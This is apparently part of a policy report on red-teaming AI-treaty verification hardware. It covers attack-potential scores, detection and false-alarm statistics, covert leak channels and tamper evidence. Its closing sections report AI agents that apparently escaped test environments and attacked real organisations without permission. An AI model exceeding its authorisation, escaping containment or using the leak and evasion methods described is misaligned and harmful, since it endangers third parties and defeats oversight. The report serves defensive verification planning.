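A readiness threshold can use a score for an attack's difficulty instead of its cost in dollars. Common Criteria laboratories calculate such a score, called attack potential, from the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. The closest official scale for a sealed AI server is in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It has separate scores for identification (inventing the attack and showing that it works) and exploitation (repeating it on another device by following written instructions), which are added to give the final score.

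| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / up to a day / a week / a month / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 7 |
| Skill: layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the device: public / restricted / sensitive | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| Each type of sample: non-functional / functional / fully operational | 1 / 2 / 4, times a factor for the number used | The same |
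| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke kinds | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Access that risks detection: unlimited / under an hour / under a day / a week or more | 0 / 1 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 |

Time means working time, so a day is 8 hours and a month is 180 hours. If a machine runs unattended, the laboratory counts a third of its running time. An expert has professional experience with the relevant equipment and can devise new attacks, while a proficient person knows the classic attacks. Restricted knowledge means documents that the maker gives out on request and keeps track of. Sensitive knowledge means the internal design.

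Samples are devices that the attacker uses up or studies. The points multiplier is 1 for one device, 1.5 for two, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten. A functional sample runs the final firmware but lacks the real keys, so it can't work in the real system.

Standard equipment includes soldering irons and heat guns. Specialised equipment, such as lasers and precision milling machines, is harder to get but does not take undue effort to obtain. ENISA also classes focused ion beam systems as specialised, although it says few people can use such tools well. Ansari expects only states to edit circuits with them. A treaty body that followed his tiers might therefore not require a commercial laboratory to attempt an attack that European evaluators consider within its reach.

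The last factor, which ENISA calls the window of opportunity, covers how long the attacker needs access to the device while at risk of detection. "Unlimited" means there is no such risk. If a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks, the attack doesn't count, so designers can rule out some slow attacks just by changing keys more often.

The total for the easiest attack determines the product's rating. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) uses different points and bands:

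| The product resists attackers with this potential | Security boxes | Smartcards and similar devices |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–13.5 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 14–15.5 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 16–24.5 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 25–34.5 | 25–30 |
| High | 35 or more | 31 or more |

The European Commission had not yet made either document legally binding when ENISA published these February 2025 versions. May 2026 slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, show the same smartcard bands.

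### One attack, several scores

In a hypothetical attack, someone opens a sealed enclosure, copies a signing key and closes the enclosure without leaving a trace. An expert first spends more than a month developing the attack in a private laboratory, using internal design documents, a laser and five functional samples. A proficient technician can then repeat it on a real device in six hours.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
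|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 2 |
| Skill | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 0, because the instructions contain it |
| Samples | 8 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Access that risks detection | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 14 |

The total of 35 is just enough for a High rating. But if the treaty body publishes the design, the enclosure loses the three points for knowledge and its rating drops to Moderate. If the prover also has unlimited time alone with the equipment, the score falls by another three points to 29. If the expert also needs only four samples instead of five, it falls to 25, the bottom of the Moderate band. The enclosure is the same in every case, so a score means little unless the laboratory also publishes its assumptions.

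On the smartcard scale the original attack scores 26, only Moderate, because that scale gives no points for using fewer than ten samples or for risky access. For verification hardware, it also matters that the scale gives no points for exploitation if the attack reveals a master key shared by every device, since the attack only has to succeed once. The score then falls to 17, or to 13 if the design is published, and 13 is too low for any rating.

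The scores also depend on who helps the attacker. The smartcard scale adds nine points if an attacker needs the most closely guarded test samples, which give more control than the finished product and never leave the developer. A prover with the chip maker's help could ask for them. The same attack might be much easier for one government than for the other, so a treaty body would have to score it separately for each country.

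Neither scale was designed for attackers as strong as those a treaty would face. On the security-box scale, any project longer than a month gets the same points for time, and the number of people doesn't affect the score. The billion-dollar operation that Thiergart and colleagues assume could therefore score the same as six weeks' work by a small laboratory. ENISA expects testing a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months. A rating of High therefore shows that a competent laboratory, in about that much work, found no attack easier than the rating implies. The scores are useful for comparing attacks and setting a minimum standard, but they can't show that equipment would withstand an attack by a state.

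Laboratories also negotiate the scores with developers, who can challenge a laboratory's reasoning before certification. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. A treaty would need a judge whom both governments accept, or at least a rule that the lower score stands until someone disproves it.

### When the risk of being caught is enough

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied groups whose members distrust each other but want to calculate something together from their private data, where a cheater faces some chance of being caught. In *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, Nargis and Hasan call the minimum fixed probability of catching a cheater the deterrence factor. They say protocols for this model are much more efficient than those for an adversary who will do anything.

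Cankaya applies the idea to treaties. Cheating is deterred when *pC* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If a secret training run is worth $20 billion to a government, and being caught would cost it $100 billion in sanctions, lost trade and a rival that no longer holds back, the verifier needs a chance of detection above 20%. If the government would also lose the benefit of the training run when caught, the condition becomes *pC* > (1 − *p*)*G*, and anything above about 17% is enough.

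These dollar figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones very confidently. If half of all detections end in an argument about whether the equipment malfunctioned, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 40%. Even certain detection wouldn't deter a government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage worth more than $100 billion and to keep it after being caught. Engineers can measure *p* and how much computing an attempt gains, but governments have to judge *C* and *G*.

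Repeated cheating is easier to catch. If a prover makes 50 attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For the verifier, this is the main advantage of facing a covert adversary, because a weak check can become a strong one over time, though this may happen slowly. A prover that keeps cheating until it is caught will make an average of 19 undetected attempts first. If each attempt hides a week of training, those 19 weeks might be all the prover wants.

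The 92% also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely if the prover has rehearsed on a replica and uses only its best method. For example, the 5% could be an average over 100 methods, of which the system always catches five and never catches the other 95. A prover that picks one method at random and uses it 50 times would then have a 5% chance of being caught, not 92%. If it rehearsed first, its chance of being caught would be close to zero.

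Random checks are more robust because the prover can't use a replica to learn which records the verifier will choose, provided the verifier chooses them after the prover has committed to them. But the prover can still learn through rehearsal how to make a false record that passes a check. A trial should therefore report how often the system selects a false record for checking and how often it recognises a selected record as false. Checking more records increases the first rate, but doesn't help if the second is zero.

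Rehearsal has limits for the prover too. To be 95% confident of at least a 90% chance of getting through 50 real attempts undetected, a prover would need about 1,420 undetected rehearsals. It could run that many overnight for a software attack, but an attack that involves opening an enclosure by hand would take years and a great many enclosures. The replica might also differ from the real system in some way the prover hasn't noticed. Designers can make rehearsal less useful by basing the final check on something physical, slow and hard to copy.

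Organisers can imitate a state's rehearsals by giving the red team a replica to practise on for several months. The team would then announce its method, and only its attempts on the real equipment would count toward the detection rate. Counting failed practice attempts as well would make the equipment look better than it is.

### What a clean trial shows

Suppose that 30 attempts to defeat a seal all fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^30, which equals 5% when *p* is 9.5%. So if the attempts are independent and comparable, the organisers can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below about 10%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 attempts, all of them failures.

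The same arithmetic applies to detection. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of attempts, the organisers would need it to catch 59 out of 59. If it missed one, they would need more attempts to support the same claim.

The result can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. If a team tries to lift a seal 400 times and always fails, the results suggest that the chance of success is below 0.75%. But if the team made those attempts on only 30 seals, and a seal from a bad production batch would fail every time, it is better to count seals, which raises the upper limit to about 10%. Counting teams raises it further. When three teams all fail to break a prototype, the statistics alone can't rule out a 63% chance that a fourth, equally good team would succeed.

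Real attackers learn from each failure, so a thirty-first attempt is not independent of the first thirty or comparable to them. Someone may also publish a new technique after the trial, or the prover may have one unknown to the red team. The calculation works reasonably well for routine tasks, such as ordinary inspectors noticing a resealed enclosure or technicians installing a tap correctly. It is almost no help in predicting whether a clever person will one day find a flaw in the firmware.

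A report should therefore give the limit only for tasks that the team repeated under similar conditions. For one-off attacks, a list of the methods the team tried and the time spent on each is more informative than a percentage.

### How many flaws nobody found

When two teams search for flaws separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

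Say one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and that six are the same. The second team found six of the first team's 12, or half, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves about four still to find. The estimate isn't precise because the numbers are so small. If the teams had shared five flaws instead of six, the same calculation would have given a total of 24, with seven still to find.

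A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose five of the six shared flaws were ones that any competent team would have found, such as an open debugging port. Those five show only that both teams were competent. Excluding them, the first team found seven hard flaws and the second found five, with one in common, which suggests 7 × 5 ÷ 1 = 35 hard flaws. The prototype would then have 40 flaws, of which 24 would still be undiscovered, six times as many undiscovered flaws as in the simple estimate.

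Teams that read the same papers and buy the same tools make the estimate too low. So does an agency that reports only the flaws it expects others to find, because this increases the overlap while hiding the agency's best discoveries. The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks only software and the other only enclosures, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

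Organisers can improve the estimate by sorting the flaws by attack potential and calculating the overlap separately for the harder ones. Even then, no formula can count a flaw that neither team could have found, such as a change to the dopants in a chip. The estimate is a better reason to continue a trial than to stop it. If the teams have found many hard flaws but few in common, more almost certainly remain. A large overlap might mean that few flaws remain, or only that the teams think alike.

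### False alarms and leaks

A detection rate means nothing without a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that always sounds an alarm would catch every attempt to cheat. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. At one million workloads a day and one false mismatch per million, the verifier would get one false alarm a day on average. If the prover cheated once in a year and the system caught it, only one of about 366 alarms that year would be real.

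Some of today's prototypes are much noisier. Kimpson's power monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of monitoring a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean about 11 an hour. Inspectors would have to wait for a pattern across many chips or over several days before acting, and a red team would try to hide training by avoiding that pattern.

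False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a prover that is caught can more easily blame a fault. But Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. He cites the mistaken claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. He wants tests to identify the common false alarms and their causes, and an agreed procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage until the parties can attribute the alarm to error or malice. He leaves the design of that procedure open.

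A prover could exploit this uncertainty by deliberately causing harmless faults for several months. The verifier might then raise the alarm threshold or get used to ignoring certain alarms, and the prover could start cheating. A red team should try this, so a trial must last long enough for the people monitoring the alarms to become less attentive. The organisers should also measure detection and false alarms at the same threshold. Otherwise, a builder could pass the detection test with a sensitive setting and the false-alarm test with a relaxed one.

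Tolerating faults can also let data leak out. Suppose the parties agree to ignore up to ten mismatches in every batch of 1,000 checks, and the verifier can see which checks failed. A malicious machine in the recomputation room could send a message through its choice of which checks to spoil. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 possible choices, enough to encode about 78 bits, so two batches could carry a 128-bit encryption key. If the room reported only the number of mismatches, the machine could send fewer than four bits per batch. But the verifier then couldn't investigate individual mismatches, and the prover could hide false records among them.

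A rule on leaks also needs a numerical limit, which should depend on the secret. A leak of 78 bits a month would be useless for copying a model with billions of weights, but it would expose a short key within two months. Deterrence also works less well against leaks than against evasion, because the other side still has the secret even if the government catches the spy and expels the inspectors.

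A pass rule for one claim might therefore combine three tests. First, the monitor must catch each of 59 attempts to hide at least 1,000 GPU-days of training within 30 days. Second, at the same alarm threshold, no more than two alarms a month may remain unexplained after the agreed investigation. Third, the team playing the verifier must fail to recover a 128-bit secret planted in a dummy model. The numbers are only examples, but the rule needs all three tests because a system could pass two by sacrificing the third. For example, a monitor that records everything might do very well on the first two and fail the last.

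### Evidence of tampering or resistance to it

Ansari argues that tamper resistance need not be perfect, which implies a different pass rule for each kind of attacker. Hardware would pass against companies and non-state groups if tampering cost more than some threshold, and against states if tampering left evidence. He compares the rule for states to the IAEA's safeguards. Inspectors would look for evidence by examining the equipment, cutting open chips or checking a chip registry for inconsistencies.

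The practical case for accepting less than perfect resistance is strong. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. He warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for long enough, and governments depend on that concentration to require such features. A treaty that required perfect resistance might therefore never have any hardware to rely on. Cankaya also doubts that anyone will soon guarantee protection against a highly capable attacker whose abilities are unknown, if that is possible at all. His design relies on guards, cameras and inspections as well as seals.

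How well tamper evidence works depends mainly on how many devices an attacker must open. If a prover needs 5,000 chips and each enclosure holds eight, it must open about 600 enclosures. Inspectors who examine a random 1% of enclosures each month would see about 12 of the opened ones during a two-month training run. Even if they recognised a resealed enclosure only 10% of the time, they would have a 72% chance of catching at least one, assuming their mistakes were independent. That is well above the 20% chance of detection that was enough to deter the prover in the earlier example.

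The result is very different if the prover needs to open only one device, for example to steal a key shared by every network tap. The inspectors have about a 2% chance of examining that device in those two months, and no chance if it is a spare that they never see. Shared keys therefore need tamper-resistant protection, though it would be better to design the system without them. Secrets whose theft can't be undone need the same protection, as does hardware meant to block forbidden computing and not just record it.

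Some attacks leave no evidence because they don't require opening the device. For example, an attacker may be able to read a key from a device's electromagnetic emissions without touching it. An intact seal also doesn't rule out a back door built into the chip before it was sealed, which is the attack by a state that Ansari worries about most. His standard therefore works for tampering after installation, and a trial would have to test the supply chain separately.

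Inspectors also have to notice the evidence of tampering. The first attack on ENISA's list for security boxes is to warm a tamper-evident sticker, sometimes with just a hairdryer, until it peels off cleanly. To test a tamper-evident standard, organisers could have the red team open and reseal some enclosures, mix them with untouched ones and give the whole batch to ordinary inspectors with the time they would have in a real data centre. They should count both the opened enclosures that inspectors miss and the untouched ones that inspectors call suspicious. With 500,000 enclosures in service and 1% inspected each month, wrongly flagging 5% of those inspected would mean 250 false alarms a month.

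## What should follow a pass or a failure

Before the trial, the parties should agree on the pass rule and on who will get the details of the attack if the red team breaks the prototype, who will judge the repair, and whether they can keep using the rest of the system.

### Repairs and repeat attacks

The outside body that collects the findings would pass the details to the builders. It should tell the governments only which claims the equipment can no longer support, because the prover could use a full report to cheat until the repair was ready. The prover may still learn the details if the builder is in its country, so the verifier should stop relying on those claims the day the notice goes out.

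Claims that don't depend on the broken part can stand. If someone finds a way to make a network tap report false hashes, the verifier can no longer trust the record of what left the cluster, but it can still use the power sensors to estimate how busy the chips were.

The builders shouldn't judge their own repairs. Intel and AMD, for example, fixed their processors against the BadRAM attack, and the researchers behind BadRAM got round the fixes about a year later. The team that found the flaw should attack the repaired version, but it may concentrate on its old method. A second team should attack it too, because it would be more likely to notice a new flaw.

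The possible repairs depend on where the flaw is. The table below applies the remedies that Baker and colleagues list for software, firmware and silicon, and extends them to seals and installation.

| Where the flaw is | Remedy | What to attack again | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the verifier's machines | A patch | The patch and any program that uses its output | Keep collecting records and recheck them later |
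| Firmware that accepts updates | A patch that both governments approve | The patch, the update process and the device's attestations | No claims that rest on this device alone |
| Silicon, or startup firmware in read-only memory | Another method, or new chips | The other method, or the new chip as a new device | No reliance on the chip's signatures |
| A stolen key | Revoke it and issue another | The route by which the attacker got it | Reject statements signed since the earliest possible theft |
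| A seal, enclosure or tap | A new part | The part, and whether inspectors notice tampering | More frequent inspections |
| Installation | New instructions and a check of every site | An installation by ordinary technicians | Treat unchecked sites as unverified |

Revoking a key only helps if the prover can't steal the next one. The TEE.fail attack took no more than about 15 minutes. If the verifier replaced the key every week and the prover needed 15 minutes to steal each new one, the prover could forge signatures for all but 15 minutes of the week.

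Delaying an urgent patch until the red team has tested it leaves a known vulnerability open, but installing it immediately puts untested code in every data centre. The parties could install the patch for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and keep the affected claims suspended until the red team has finished testing it.

A flaw found after installation also casts doubt on everything the device has reported so far. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings first with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then with narrowly applied intrusive checks, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. The early steps suit a newly discovered flaw, but penalties don't, because the flaw shows only that a government could have cheated. If the prover had to keep its old records, as in Cankaya's design, the verifier could recheck some of them before asking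 for anything more.

### Relying on the equipment in stages

A device that isn't good enough for a treaty may still be useful for something smaller, such as a voluntary pilot in which a company installs the device and faces no penalty for what the device reports. The pilot can start before anyone knows whether a determined state could evade the device. But if the cluster holds a valuable model, the company needs evidence that the device won't leak it. A short trial that tests only for leaks would be enough to begin with, and the company could skip even that by running a model whose weights are already public.

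The next stage could be a commitment that does little harm if someone breaks it. For example, two governments might each let the other confirm that a particular model went through agreed safety tests before release. Baker and colleagues note that narrow claims about what a developer did would let the verifier skip or simplify some checks. By this stage, a small paid team with full knowledge of the equipment should have spent several months attacking it, and the builders should have fixed any cheap attack the team found. Ordinary business records could also help. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage data as ready to use now but thinks on-chip metering still needs research.

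A treaty that limits training, with sanctions for violations, needs much stronger evidence. Before governments rely on the hardware, several teams should have attacked the complete system, including production units and equipment that ordinary technicians installed. The governments would also need detection and false-alarm rates measured at the same threshold, and an estimate of what each successful attack would cost to repeat across thousands of chips.

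Moving a device to a higher stage should require a new trial, even if the device has run smoothly for years at its current stage. A government that has found a way to cheat has little reason to use it while the stakes are low, because doing so might reveal the method for almost no gain. The device would then have a perfect record when the treaty came into force, even though that government could still cheat.

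Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews can fill some of the gap, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They also counted the people whom AI developers credited for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18%. The 1% is invented, and people who work together don't decide independently, but the comparison shows how much the chance of a report depends on the number of people involved.

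That number may fall. Baker and colleagues expect these programmes to become less effective as AI systems take over more of AI development. Governments that use them as a stopgap should therefore not assume they can wait indefinitely for the hardware.

### The case against a strict gate

The obvious objection to a trial is delay, but the delay seems tolerable, especially if the red team attacks early versions during development. Ansari cites an estimate that developing governance features for chips and getting them into widespread use would take five and a half to eight years. A one-year trial at the end would add between 13% and 18% to that time.

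The same trial is a much bigger burden for equipment that engineers can build quickly. A small team might build a demonstration network tap in a few months, so a year of attacks could more than double the time before anyone relied on it. According to Ansari, the computing used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would quadruple during the trial, and by then the governments might have missed their chance to limit the models that worried them most.

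Strictly requiring a pass before anyone relies on the hardware could also let opponents stall a treaty. A government that didn't want inspections could say that the attackers were too weak, ask for another team, or wait until just before the deadline to reveal a flaw. AI companies that opposed the treaty could cause similar delays by being slow to lend chips. A government can always refuse to sign, but the trial gives it a respectable excuse for delay, and it might find it easier to hold up a trial for three years than to reject the treaty openly.

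If the parties fixed the red team, the pass rule and the closing date before the trial, anyone who wanted to stop the equipment being used after that date would have to demonstrate an attack. A demonstrated attack should stop reliance even if the government that reports it withheld it for months, because the flaw is real whatever the motive.

Skipping the trial carries a less visible risk that a government will trust an untested device and neglect other checks that were working. Take the earlier example, in which a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Suppose that interviews and intelligence work provide a 30% chance. The government then installs a device that it believes will catch 90% of violations, and cuts the other work until it provides only a 10% chance. If the prover can defeat the device, the real chance of detection has fallen from 30% to 10%, and cheating has become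 worthwhile.

Evading the device would do little damage unless governments relied on its reports. They could install it early and compare its reports with other evidence, without cutting any other monitoring. A leak could do serious damage even then, because a device could be used to steal a model whether or not anyone trusts its reports. The best compromise seems to be to require leak tests before the device is installed near valuable models, and evasion tests before any government relies on its reports. This would avoid much of the delay of finishing every test before installation, without creating false confidence.

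### How long a pass lasts

A pass applies to one design at one time. A new chip, a firmware update or a change of factory can introduce a flaw that the red team could not have found. An old design can also become easier to attack without changing, as happened when equipment for spying on a server's memory became cheap.

The amount of hidden computing that a treaty can tolerate may shrink as well. Baker and colleagues point out that AI developers need less computing over time to reach a given capability, so methods with wide margins of error suit the early years of an agreement best. Suppose a monitor can miss 5% of a cluster's computing, and every year better algorithms double what developers can do with the same computing. After three years, the hidden 5% would achieve as much as 40% of the cluster could at the start, even if the monitor were as accurate as when it passed.

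Each pass should expire, perhaps after a year for firmware and after longer for a simple tap or seal. Some events, such as a published break of a similar product, should trigger a new trial sooner. In each new trial, the red team could rerun its old attacks, then spend most of its effort on whatever had changed in the equipment or in the attackers' tools, of which AI systems are currently changing fastest.

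### What AI attackers can do

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

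The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research department. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both costs are within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for a hobbyist. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

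The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and some Windows protections were off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to shield. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI still considers the result a conservative estimate of what the models can do, partly because a bigger budget or a human guide might improve on it.

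The test in Zero Energy had no defenders, which matters more for some treaty attacks than for others. A verifier trying to steal a model would have to get past the prover's security staff. A prover trying to evade the checks employs those staff, so its position is closer to that of the AI models in the test.

AI attackers are also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by how long a task takes a human expert. AISI says the trend isn't a forecast, but if it continued for the 18 months of Lucid Computing's planned testbed, the length would grow about 14-fold. The results of AI attacks in the first month would then be weak evidence of the equipment's security in the last.

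### AI attacks on chip designs

Two contests have asked people to attack hardware designs with AI. In CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack* (2025), held at New York University, student teams used AI tools to hide malicious circuits, called hardware Trojans, in open-source designs. The first challenge used a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, and had three difficulty levels. Teams had to submit complete logs of their conversations with the AI. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, won, and one from the University of New South Wales came second. The organisers' announcement doesn't give success rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the AI did.

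The 2026 contest required the AI to work more independently. *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026), from Texas A&M University's SETH Lab, asked for AI agents that could find security flaws in a chip design, insert Trojans and overcome techniques for disguising a circuit. The judges were to score how often the agents succeeded, how little human help they needed and how well they coped with different designs. The finals were due on 26 July at a chip-design conference in California, but the contest page lists no results.

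Both contests are relevant to back doors inserted before manufacture. If AI can insert a Trojan with little help, fewer engineers need to know about it, so fewer could report it. Testers can use similar tools to look for flaws. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated AI workflow to examine one control module in an open-source Nvidia accelerator. In simulation, the module passed on 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues don't claim that real devices are vulnerable, since another part of the chip might block such requests first.

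None of this shows that AI can defeat a sealed enclosure. The agents worked on a simulated network or on chip designs, where they could try something, see the result and try again within seconds. They didn't have to open a package without destroying the chip, or aim a laser at the right transistor. Someone has to do these things by hand, and each failed attempt may ruin a device.

AI could still reduce the effort that physical attacks take by helping people plan them and interpret the measurements. Even a modest time saving can change a security rating. The hypothetical enclosure attack in the previous section scored 35 points on ENISA's scale, just enough for a High rating, partly because an expert needed more than a month to develop it. If AI cut that to three weeks, the score would fall to 33 and the rating to Moderate. Organisers could measure AI's effect by giving one of two equally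 skilled hardware teams the best available AI tools and comparing their progress.

### Keeping AI attackers contained

AI agents would be useful in a red-team trial because they are cheap enough to run after every firmware update, but they can also attack targets outside the trial. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents being tested had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters.

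A breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public the same month. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes how an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

A trial of verification hardware would be harder to contain than an ordinary hacking test. The organisers would ask the agents to get data out of a closely monitored cluster without setting off an alarm, which an agent would also have to do to escape. An agent that succeeded might reach the real internet by a route nobody knew about. If it then broke into a Chinese or American government system, that government might not believe it was an accident.

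After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and the mistake in the router's settings shows that even experienced testers can get network isolation wrong.

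Organisers of a treaty trial should go further and put the agents in a building with no outside connection, using dummy models and keys that no real device accepts. A fake internet inside the building could record whatever the agents managed to send out. The people watching should have the authority to cut the power without asking either government. The trial would lose some realism, because the agents couldn't look up a new exploit or rent a server. But the organisers could supply reference material offline and leave attacks that need the real internet to human teams.

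The agents' logs also need protection, since they may contain working attacks on unrepaired equipment. China would have good reason to object to running the agents on an American company's servers, and the United States would object to Chinese ones. A treaty body could avoid this by running a model with public weights on its own machines. AISI says such models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If they do, anyone else with enough computing power could run the same attackers, without the safeguards, against any verification equipment they could obtain.
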